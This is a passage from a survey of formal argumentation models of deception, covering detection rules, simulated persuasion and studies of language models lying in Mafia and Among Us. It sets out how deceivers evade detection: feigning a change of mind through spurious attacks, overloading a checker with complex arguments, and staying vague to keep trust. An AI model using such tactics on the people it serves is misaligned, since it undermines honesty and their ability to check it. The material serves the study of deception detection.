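Arisaka and colleagues make the same objection with their Mafia endgame. Colin, the ordinary civilian, first guesses that Dana is the killer, and her reply attacks that guess. If he names Kurt instead, he has put forward two arguments that attack each other, and the rule flags him as a deceiver although he has only responded to new information.

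The rule also fails to catch Kurt, the real killer. He falsely claims that he is the detective and that Dana is the killer, but these two claims do not attack each other. The argument that would contradict them is "Kurt is the killer", which he has every reason not to put forward. Dana knows that he knows it, but the rule covers only what Kurt himself has put forward. It therefore never catches a liar whose public claims do not conflict.

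One could try to protect Colin by excusing contradictions between arguments that attack each other, since a speaker may reasonably favour one at first and the other later. Arisaka and colleagues show how a liar could exploit this. In the car example, the seller recommends the car as reliable (a) while knowing about the crash (b), but later needs to mention the crash, perhaps to explain why the bonnet is a slightly different colour. Since b attacks a, the seller then has to account for the earlier recommendation.

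The seller makes the lie look like a change of mind by announcing a spurious attack of a on b, claiming that a car that runs this well cannot have been in a serious crash. The two arguments then attack each other, and the seller can say that the evidence pointed both ways, that it was reasonable to believe a at first, and that b now seems more likely.

This trick works only against the more forgiving version of the rule, because the original version flags the seller whichever way the attack runs. But Colin's two guesses and the seller's two claims have the same structure, a pair of arguments from one speaker that attack each other, so a hearer who looks only at this structure has to accuse both speakers or excuse both.

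Dana's reply does count in Colin's favour, because it attacked his first guess and gave him a visible reason to drop it. A hearer could require such a reason and excuse a reversal only if somebody else's argument came between the two claims. That rule would catch a careless seller, but a patient one would get around it by waiting for the buyer to raise some doubt about the car and then giving way to it.

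### Whether the hearer sees the contradiction

All of this assumes attack-omniscience, meaning that the hearer notices whenever two arguments conflict. Without it, a buyer who thinks the crash was a harmless knock would not notice a contradiction.

An attack-omniscient hearer might recover every real attack and still believe in a spurious one that the speaker has made up. To detect the seller's feigned change of mind, the buyer must also be able to reject the claim that a car that runs well cannot have crashed.

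If arguments consist of logical formulas, a hearer can in principle check the attacks by calculation. Denzinger's *Malicious Argumentation*, which draws on work with A. Kuipers first published in 2010, describes how a deceiver can exploit the limits of that calculation. In the systems Denzinger and Kuipers consider, an agent attacks a claim by giving a set of formulas that together contradict it. The hearer must check that the formulas contradict the claim and do not contradict one another. Without the second check, an agent could attack any claim with contradictory premises, since these imply everything in classical logic.

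In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no procedure completes these checks in every case. A practical agent therefore stops checking after a certain amount of work and follows a default. A deceiver can make an argument so complicated that the hearer reaches this limit before finding the flaw.

The consistency check is especially easy to abuse. A hearer looking for a hidden contradiction will never find one in an honest argument and won't find one in a phony argument before it has to stop searching, so it can't tell the two apart. Accepting by default lets phony arguments through, while rejecting by default also turns away valid but complicated ones. Denzinger warns that an agent that rejects by default will become more and more isolated.

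Any method that detects deception by finding conflicts can fail if a conflict takes too long to find. The seller could disclose the crash in a technical report so difficult that the sale is complete before the buyer works out how the report bears on the earlier recommendation. In Governatori and colleagues' results, computational difficulty hinders a cheat who has to search for a good plan. Here it hinders the hearer, who has to search for the conflict, while the cheat only has to construct one difficult argument.

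### Three rules applied to the same cases

The hearer cannot tell Colin from the seller by their public arguments alone, and so needs other information. Arisaka and colleagues use facts for this. Under their rule, Dana can judge Kurt dishonest only because she knows that he is the killer and that he knows it.

Their definitions make this knowledge more secure than it usually is. If Dana treats one of Kurt's arguments as a fact, then by definition Kurt knows that it is true. A detective can be this certain that a killer knows his own role in the crime, but a car buyer can rarely be this certain that the seller knows about a crash. The register may prove that the car crashed without showing that the present owner, who bought it two years later, has heard about it.

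The table compares this rule with Sakama's contradiction rule and with Takahashi and Yokohama's failed-excuse test, under which a speaker counts as dishonest if they cannot answer a suspicion. It takes the attacks as the speakers announce them and uses grounded semantics for the excuses. Kurt's lie is judged just after he first tells it.

| Case and hearer | Contradiction | Failed excuse | Mismatch with known facts |
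|---|---|---|---|
| Colin honestly switches his guess; Dana judges | accused | accused | undetermined |
| Kurt tells a consistent lie; Dana judges | missed | caught | caught |
| Kurt tells a consistent lie; Colin judges | missed | missed | undetermined |
| The seller feigns a change of mind; the buyer first hears of the crash from the seller | caught | caught | undetermined |
| The seller does the same; the buyer knew from the start that the seller knew | caught | caught | caught |
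| *False accusations* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Deceptions not caught* | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The failed-excuse test wrongly classes Colin as deceptive as soon as he names Kurt. Dana can then accuse him of having hidden that guess when he made his first one. His only reply is to repeat the first guess, which the rules forbid because the two guesses attack each other and so form a cycle. The buyer catches the seller in the same way. If hearers could raise only what they thought the speaker knew at the time, Dana could not accuse Colin unless she had already thought of his other guess. But a buyer who first heard of the crash from the seller could not accuse the seller either.

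When Dana uses known facts, she does not accuse Colin, because his new guess is acceptable both in public and in her model of him. The rule does not help the buyer who learns about the crash from the seller, because it applies only to the latest announcement, which is true. The informed buyer catches the seller at the original recommendation, before any contradiction arises.

Five hand-picked cases cannot give error rates. The failed-excuse test and the known-facts rule make two errors each, but the failed-excuse test makes so few only because the table contains a single honest guesser. In a game full of civilians who keep revising their guesses, Dana would accuse many innocent players. A hearer with no inside knowledge must choose between suspecting everyone who reverses a position and suspecting nobody, and both are poor options.

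### Estimating dishonesty from behaviour

A hearer could look at how someone behaves over a whole debate instead of looking for proof about a single argument. Kontarinis and Toni (2015), in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, tried this in a simulation. Their users debate one central argument, called the issue. Each user has a private framework of attacks and supports and wants to raise or lower the issue's strength, a score between 0 and 1. On each turn, a user adds an attack or a support to the public framework, or passes.

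A user lies by adding an attack or support that is not in the user's private framework. A user hides by passing when a relation in that framework would change the issue's score. Kontarinis and Toni try to predict both from three measures that anyone can calculate from the debate, given some idea of what typical users think:

- *Activity* is the share of a user's turns that are not passes. Someone who makes two contributions and passes three times scores 0.4.
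- *Opinionatedness* is how one-sided the user's effect on the issue has been. It is the size of the user's net effect divided by the total size of all the changes the user caused. Someone who raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7 and later lowers it from 0.5 to 0 has changed it by 0.5 in each direction, so the net effect is zero and so is the opinionatedness.
- *Classifiability* is how closely the user resembles the nearest of several known types of user, each with its own typical framework. If a user agrees with the closest type on two relations and disagrees on one, the score is 2/3.

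Silence counts as disagreement with a type only if the type's framework contains a relation that nobody has introduced, so users do not lose points for not repeating what someone else has already said.

Kontarinis and Toni predict that a user with above-average activity and opinionatedness and below-average classifiability lies more than average. They reason that liars have more to say because they can make things up, that they lie only to push the issue one way, and that their inventions fit no known type. They expect a user with below-average activity and above-average opinionatedness to hide more than average, because a hider speaks only when it helps.

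Each debate in the simulation had three randomly generated types of user, with four users of each type. One of the four was always honest, one could lie, one could hide and one could do both. The frameworks were trees with at most 20 arguments, and every user copied each relation of their type's framework with a probability of 90%. Users chose whichever available move helped their side most at that moment. If every truthful contribution would have hurt their side, users who could hide passed, while the others had to make one anyway.

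Over 100,000 debates, this gave 1.2 million users to classify. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| | Lying | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 163,408 | 211,514 |
| Wrongly flagged | 73,829 | 193,378 |
| Missed | 236,082 | 181,611 |
| Correctly not flagged | 726,681 | 613,497 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 69% | 52% |
| Share of above-average offenders flagged | 41% | 54% |

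Kontarinis and Toni regard these results as preliminary support for both hypotheses. The lying test does better than chance. About a third of the users lied more than average, so flagging users at random would be right about a third of the time, while the test's flags are right 69% of the time. But the test misses most of the users who lied more than average. The hiding test is weaker, because it classifies 69% of users correctly and never flagging anyone would classify 67% correctly.

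Wrongly flagged users include both those who never lied and those who lied a little less than average, so the published totals don't show how often the method flags a user who never lied. A debate administrator would most want to know this before acting on a flag. Kontarinis and Toni suggest using the method only to raise red flags.

The method treats a reversal very differently than Sakama's rule does. Someone who argues for the issue and later against it has low opinionatedness, so neither hypothesis leads to a flag, and Colin's change of mind would count in his favour. A liar could exploit this by making a few harmless points for the other side. An expert who speaks often, has good evidence for one side and knows things that no familiar type of user knows is most at risk of a false accusation, because such a person looks just like the predicted liar.

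The simulation does not test how serious these problems are, because no user changes their mind or tries to avoid being flagged. The honest users are also unusually forthcoming, since they must disclose even arguments that hurt their own side. Real people pass because they are tired or shy, or don't realise that what they know is relevant. Kontarinis and Toni propose trying the method on real debates and following users from one debate to another. They also want to learn the link between the measures and dishonesty from data instead of guessing it.

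### Testing the rules against known beliefs

Kontarinis and Toni used simulated debates because, in 2015, they knew of no collection of real ones that recorded which participants were malicious. A fair comparison of the detection rules would need such a collection. For each statement, it would also have to record which arguments and attacks the speaker believed in and what each hearer knew about the speaker at that moment. The speakers would have to include people who honestly change their minds and people who pretend to.

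In games such as Mafia, the cards reveal everyone's role at the end. They show that Kurt lied about being the detective, but not whether Colin believed his own guess. To record such beliefs, players could write down whom they suspect before each statement and hand in the notes after the game. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* used human ratings to check its measure of deception. Such ratings could replace the notes only if the raters knew what the speakers believed. Raters who see only the conversation, like the car buyer, cannot tell whether a speaker was deceptive or honestly changed their mind.

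Software agents make the record easier to obtain, since a researcher can save an agent's private framework at every turn. A modest but useful extension of Kontarinis and Toni's simulation would have some honest users learn new arguments halfway through and revise their views, while some liars imitate them by announcing spurious attacks. Researchers could count how many real changes of mind each rule flags and how many feigned ones it misses. If the liars produce the same public arguments and attacks as the honest users, a rule that uses only those arguments and attacks will flag both groups equally often.

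## When deception benefits the deceiver

A car seller can tell a lie that nobody detects and still gain nothing from it. The buyer might have bought the car anyway, or might turn it down because of its colour. So a deceiver has to consider the chance of getting caught, what honesty would have achieved, and whether the two people will deal with each other again.

Arisaka and colleagues write that agents deceive for "tactical motives". Four such motives recur in the models, and each makes sense only under certain conditions.

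| Motive | Example | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Winning without an honest reply | The prosecutor says it was not dark, although he knows the light was broken | Silence would lose, and the opponent does not know what defeats the claim |
| Keeping a damaging argument from view | Alice does not tell Bob that Professor Charlie is strict | Bob does not already know, nobody else will tell him, and Alice could not answer the objection honestly |
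| Hiding one's role | Kurt, the killer, says he is the detective | The player with the deciding vote cannot check, and trusts him at least as much as his accuser |
| Protecting one's credibility | Kurt says only that Dana may be bluffing | The players will meet again, and someone would have noticed a lie |

The first motive comes down to a simple comparison. Suppose a win is worth 1, an honest reply wins with probability h, and a lie wins with probability p. Suppose also that a lie that fails comes to light and costs the liar c. Lying then pays if

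p − (1 − p)c > h

A player in Sakama's game who has no honest reply has h = 0. The game has no penalty for exposure, so c = 0 too, and any lie with some chance of success is worth telling. If the loss from exposure were three times the gain from winning, the same player should lie only if the lie's chance of success, p, is more than three quarters. Staying close to one's own beliefs, as Sakama advises, is a rough way to raise p.

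Withholding an argument makes sense only if the hearer would still find it decisive after hearing everything the speaker can honestly say against it. In Takahashi and Yokohama's scenarios, Alice knows that Charlie can help with Bob's promotion, which defeats the objection that Charlie is strict. If Bob has no answer to that, she could mention both facts and he would still accept her recommendation, so hiding Charlie's strictness gains her nothing and risks exposure.

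Kurt has the clearest motive to lie. If he admits that he is the killer, both other players name him and he loses, so lying cannot leave him worse off within a single game.

### Simulated persuasion with and without dishonesty

Kokusho and Takahashi simulated dialogues like Alice and Bob's to see how much dishonesty helps the persuader. They started from five frameworks, each containing every argument that anyone could make. Each framework was a tree with the persuader's opening argument at the root. It had fewer than 20 arguments, including five to seven that nothing attacked, and no argument had more than three attackers. They based these limits on real arguments about a social issue in a laboratory experiment.

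One agent knew the whole tree and the other knew about half of it. One of them also started with a model of the other, covering that half, while the other started with no model. This gave four types of starting position. Each type had ten versions for each of the five trees, making 50 cases per type and 200 in all.

For each case, the program ran every possible dialogue. The persuader won a dialogue by persuading the hearer or by exposing the hearer as dishonest. Kokusho and Takahashi call her "dominant" in a case if she won at least as many dialogues as she lost. The table shows the share of cases in which she was dominant. The hearer could be dishonest throughout, and both agents could pass at any time.

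| Who knows the whole tree | Who has a model of the other | Honest persuader | Dishonest persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Persuader | 32% | 36% |
| Hearer | Hearer | 40% | 40% |
| Persuader | Hearer | 60% | 62% |
| Hearer | Persuader | 40% | 40% |

In total, the persuader was dominant in 86 of the 200 cases when she had to be honest and in 89 when she could be dishonest. These counts are not success rates, because a persuader who wins 51% of the dialogues in a case counts the same as one who wins them all. Kokusho and Takahashi say in their abstract that dishonesty affects the chance of persuading someone, but they report no significant effect in their discussion. The difference of three cases is more consistent with the discussion.

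The rule about passing had a larger effect. When agents could pass only if they had no other move, the dishonest persuader's share rose from 40% to 64% in the last row of the table and fell from 62% to 50% in the third row.

In two cases, dishonesty changed the result unexpectedly. An honest persuader could not win any dialogues, but a dishonest one could win a few, even though the hearer did not come to believe her dishonest arguments. Because she had more arguments to put forward, the hearer had to answer more often and sometimes gave a dishonest answer, which she could challenge and expose. In one of the cases, this happened in 22 dialogues, or 2% of the total.

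The simulation probably understates what a skilled liar could gain. It counts every possible dialogue equally, so its dishonest persuader in effect picks among honest and dishonest arguments without a plan. Someone like Alice would lie only where she expected it to help. According to a summary of Kokusho's thesis from Kwansei Gakuin University, dishonesty and opponent models create more chances to persuade, and a new strategy based on the experiments further increased the number of successes. The summary gives no figures.

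Kokusho and Takahashi could not identify a link between the starting frameworks and the outcomes. They had expected a persuader with a model of the hearer to do better, but she was dominant in only 36% of cases, compared with 62% when the hearer had the model instead. They attributed this to differences in the hearers' frameworks. The comparison therefore changes both who has the model and the hearer's framework, and with only five trees, one unusual tree affects a fifth of every percentage. The thesis summary says that outcomes clearly depend on what each agent knows, which is a weaker claim than one about which frameworks favour which agent.

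Artificial graphs like these can show that something is possible, such as winning by provoking the hearer, or refute a general claim, such as that dishonesty always helps. They cannot show how often lying helps in real disputes, because the results depend on how the researchers build the graphs. In a tree, for example, an argument never attacks its own attacker, so a standoff like the one between Kurt and Dana cannot arise. People also choose when to lie. A seller whose car has never crashed has no reason to lie about a crash, and including such cases in an average makes lying look less useful than it is to those who do it.

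### Commissions, fees and bluffing

In these simulations, the persuader wants the hearer to accept a particular argument, whereas a bluffer may only want to look knowledgeable. Caminada uses the example of a financial adviser to show what encourages each kind of dishonesty. An adviser who earns commission wants clients to buy the products that pay him the most, so he has a reason to lie or, more likely in Caminada's view, to mention only the facts that favour those products.

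If clients pay by the hour instead, the adviser no longer has an incentive to lie in favour of one product. But clients hire an adviser because they know little about the subject, so they cannot easily judge the quality of the advice. This gives the adviser an incentive to bluff, because sounding informed can earn the same fee as real expertise, which takes time and money to acquire. Strategy-proof rules would not solve this, because they are designed for agents who care which arguments win.

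Clients can still judge an adviser by the part of the subject they know well, but Caminada notes that advisers can adapt by learning what their clients are likely to know. He once read an article in an international politics magazine that opened with a supposed Chinese saying, "may you live in interesting times". He knew that no such saying exists in Chinese, but most Western readers believe it does, so the magazine ran little risk. He doubts that it would have made the same mistake with an English saying.

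An adviser benefits from bluffing if the effort saved on research is greater than the expected loss from being caught. If checking the facts takes 10 hours and being caught would mean losing a client who provides 100 hours of paid work, bluffing benefits the adviser as long as the chance of being caught is below 10%.

Advisers can reduce the risk further by agreeing with everyone else, because if the advice proves wrong, they can say that nobody could have known. Caminada saw the results while working for a group that warned about the depletion of oil. Officials often told the group that proven reserves would last 40 years, a figure based on data from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. In the 1980s, OPEC had begun to set its members' production quotas according to their reported reserves, which were not independently audited. Iraq reported a round 100 billion barrels and later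 raised this to 112.5 billion.

The exporting countries, like an adviser on commission, stood to gain from overstating their reserves. The officials who repeated the figures had no such stake, but they also had little reason to check them. Almost none of them knew the argument that the data were unreliable. Caminada found this frustrating, but he thinks it is rational for people who cannot judge an argument to reject it in case someone is deceiving them. If he is right, deception also harms honest dissenters, because it gives people a reason to ignore them.

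### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

People may also hold back useful arguments without wanting to mislead or impress anyone. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds.

They use a framework developed by Gregor Betz, in which a position assigns true or false to each proposition under debate, so three propositions give eight possible positions. The argument "p, therefore q" rules out every position in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to the remaining position that requires changing the fewest beliefs. In the basic version, no argument rules out the true position.

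Each debater wants to maximise

u = wv − d

where v is the number of true beliefs the debater ends up with, d is the number of times the debater changed their mind about a proposition, and w is how much they care about truth. Suppose there are three propositions. A debater who starts from a random position and refuses to argue has 1.5 true beliefs on average, worth 1.5w. A debate that leaves them with two true beliefs after three changes of mind is worth 2w − 3. If w is 4.5, refusing is better (6.75 against 6), and if w is 9.5, debating is better (16 against 14.25).

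A debater's strategy is a choice of whose beliefs to use for premises and whose for conclusions, and whether to use statements that person accepts or rejects in each case. There are 16 such strategies, and refusing to debate is a 17th. The boldest debaters argue from premises they accept to a conclusion they reject, which rules out their own position and forces them to change it.

Handfield and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither debater would want to change alone. Mutual refusal is always one of these, because a single refusal ends the debate whatever the other person does. The other equilibria depend on how much the debaters care about truth:

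- If they care little, at least one of them refuses to debate.
- If they care somewhat more, one is bold and the other free-rides. The free-rider argues from their own beliefs to conclusions the other person accepts, which forces a change of mind only where the two disagree.
- If they care a great deal and the debate is short, both are bold, and they reach the most accurate beliefs.

Groups do not always become more accurate as their members care more about truth. To narrow down the equilibria, Handfield and colleagues first discard any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, which can include refusing to debate. In some cases between the range where debaters refuse and the range where one free-rides, no pair of the remaining strategies is stable, so each debater has to randomise. In equilibrium, each debater's mix of strategies must leave the other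 with no single best option. As both come to care more about truth, each has to use unhelpful strategies more often to keep the other indifferent, and their beliefs become less accurate. This happens even though Handfield and colleagues pick the most accurate equilibrium whenever several remain.

Handfield and colleagues say that their debaters are not trying to deceive each other. The model also uses classical logic, so withholding a premise cannot lead anyone to a wrong conclusion. But it shows that someone can have a good reason to hold back arguments without intending to deceive anyone.

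One version of the model allows debaters to accept some invalid arguments, either by mistake or because someone has deceived them. As these arguments become more common, refusing to debate becomes the equilibrium in more cases. This version does not model liars, because the debaters do not choose how many invalid arguments there are. But it suggests that a deceiver depends on other people being honest enough to keep everyone willing to debate.

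### Why a vague reply can beat a lie

A speaker who wants people to keep listening can avoid saying anything the listeners could disprove. Arisaka and colleagues illustrate this with the Mafia endgame. Colin, the ordinary civilian, guesses that Dana is the killer (a9). Dana replies that she is the detective (a4) and that Kurt is the killer (a5). In the original example, Kurt then lies that he is the detective (a2) and that Dana is the killer (a3), and Dana judges him dishonest.

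Suppose the killer says instead that Dana may be bluffing (a_w), which attacks both of her claims. He never knows whether there is a detective in the game, so nothing he knows for a fact contradicts a_w.

| | Kurt says he is the detective | Kurt says Dana may be bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| What the public framework supports | {a2, a3, a9} | {a_w, a9} |
| After Dana answers | {a4, a5} or {a2, a3, a9} | {a4, a5} or {a_w, a9} |
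| Dana's verdict on Kurt | dishonest | undetermined |
| Dana's trust in Kurt | may fall | stays the same |

Nothing attacks a_w at first, so it is in and both of Dana's claims are out. Colin's guess is in again, as it was after the lie. If Dana answers that she really is the detective and so is not bluffing, a4 and a_w attack each other, and Colin faces the same kind of standoff as before. Kurt gets everything he got from the lie, and Dana has no grounds to judge his vague reply dishonest.

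This works only because Colin had already accused Dana. If Colin had guessed that Kurt was the killer, casting doubt on Dana would not have refuted that guess. Kurt could say that Colin was only guessing too, but then no accepted argument would name anyone. A vague reply can remove an accusation, but Kurt would have to lie to replace it with another.

The benefit of avoiding Dana's verdict comes in later games. Suppose the three play again, drawing the roles of killer, detective and civilian at random. In a third of these games, Dana is the civilian and has to choose between Kurt and Colin. If she trusts them equally and picks at random, Kurt wins half of those games. If she has caught him lying and trusts Colin more, Kurt loses all of them, including those in which he is the detective and is telling the truth. On average, being caught loses him one win for every six games played.

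If Dana's trust never recovers, even a lie that raised Kurt's chance of winning the first game by 50 percentage points would leave him worse off after more than three further games.

It also assumes that Dana holds the lie against Kurt, which would be strange in Mafia. Everyone expects the killer to lie, so Kurt's behaviour as the killer is little evidence of how honest he will be as the detective. The argument for vagueness is stronger when people keep the same role. A used-car seller who lies this week will still be selling cars next week, with the same reasons to lie.

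### Language models in hidden-role games

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) had language models play a very similar game, *Mini-Mafia*. It starts with a killer, a detective and two ordinary villagers. The killer always eliminates a villager at night, and the detective always learns who the killer is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. Everybody knows that the game started with a detective, unlike in Arisaka and colleagues' version.

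Ten models played 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 ways of assigning models to roles. The killer won 35.4% of them. This is worse than chance, since the killer would win half the time if the killer and the detective voted against each other and the villager voted at random. Killers still had good reason to lie, because a killer who confessed would presumably almost always lose.

The killer's win rate depended heavily on the other players. Grok 3 Mini, the best villager, voted correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed its information in the first round in 99.8% of games, while in 69.9% of games Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

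Costa and Vicente summarise the results in a formula for the killer's chance of winning, p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the killer's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If m − d is −0.6, the killer wins 50% of games when v is 0, 35% when v is 1 and 14% when v is 3. But if the killer is more skilful than the detective, a more responsive villager makes the killer more likely to win.

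They report that the formula reduces prediction error by 76.6% compared with always predicting 50%. Most of that improvement comes from the fact that killers usually lose. Always predicting the average of 35.4% would already reduce the error by about 68%, according to their published figures.

These games cannot show whether Kurt should lie or stay vague, because almost every killer, winning or losing, answered an accusation by accusing the detective. In one published game, the killer, Bob, gives a reply similar to Kurt's vague one. He calls the detective's claim "suspiciously convenient", asks why a real detective would reveal herself so soon, and says he will vote against her, but he never claims a role. The villager says she is leaning towards believing the detective but votes against her, and Bob wins.

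In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) compared vagueness and lying directly. They ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few impostors try to kill the other players, the crewmates, without being identified. Each game had four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2. Another language model, Gemini, sorted the players' statements into types of deception.

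Of the statements classed as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive, 2.2% were false and 0.7% withheld relevant facts. The rest were incomplete or impossible to classify. None of these types predicted who would win. Each additional vague statement was associated with no change in the odds of winning, and each additional false one with 18% lower odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

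Vague statements were the most common type among impostors, but also among crewmates, who have no role to hide. The label may therefore mostly reflect how the model talks, and the impostors' vagueness doesn't show that they had discovered its advantages. About 98% of all statements were suggestions or requests such as "Let's all check Electrical next", which can hardly be false. The figure for withholding is probably too low, since a classifier that reads a statement may miss what the speaker left out. Milkowski and Weninger also measured wins in single games, whereas the main benefit of vagueness should come from repeated play.

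Other experiments test whether an outsider can spot the liar. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia and asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia members from the transcripts. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate on these games than on games between people. This could be because the mafia agents lied well, or because the innocent agents also sounded suspicious. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) uses a setup that favours the deceiver more, because the agent defending a correct answer and the agent defending a wrong one cannot reply to each other.

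None of these experiments tests a formal argumentation model. Milkowski and Weninger mention such models as background, but they do not represent the players' statements as arguments and attacks or calculate which arguments a player should accept. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) is closer to these models in one respect, because it uses Werewolf to examine what agents believe about hidden roles, and most formal definitions of honesty depend on beliefs. *Lies We Can See* (2026) is less similar because it places *Among Us* in a three-dimensional world where agents can also deceive through their actions, which an argumentation framework does not represent.

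Mini-Mafia would be a good place to start testing the theory, because its public arguments are few enough to write down. Its results already raise a problem for the simplest version. In Arisaka and colleagues' model, a villager who hears two players accuse each other, and has no reason to trust either more, can accept either story. The villagers in Mini-Mafia had no history with the other players, yet the killer lost about 65% of the games.

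One possible reason is that everyone knew the game had started with a detective. If only one survivor claims to be the detective, the villager has an extra reason to believe that player. The nine arguments in the original example do not include this reason. Researchers could add it to the framework as an argument and check whether killers win more often when they claim to be the detective.
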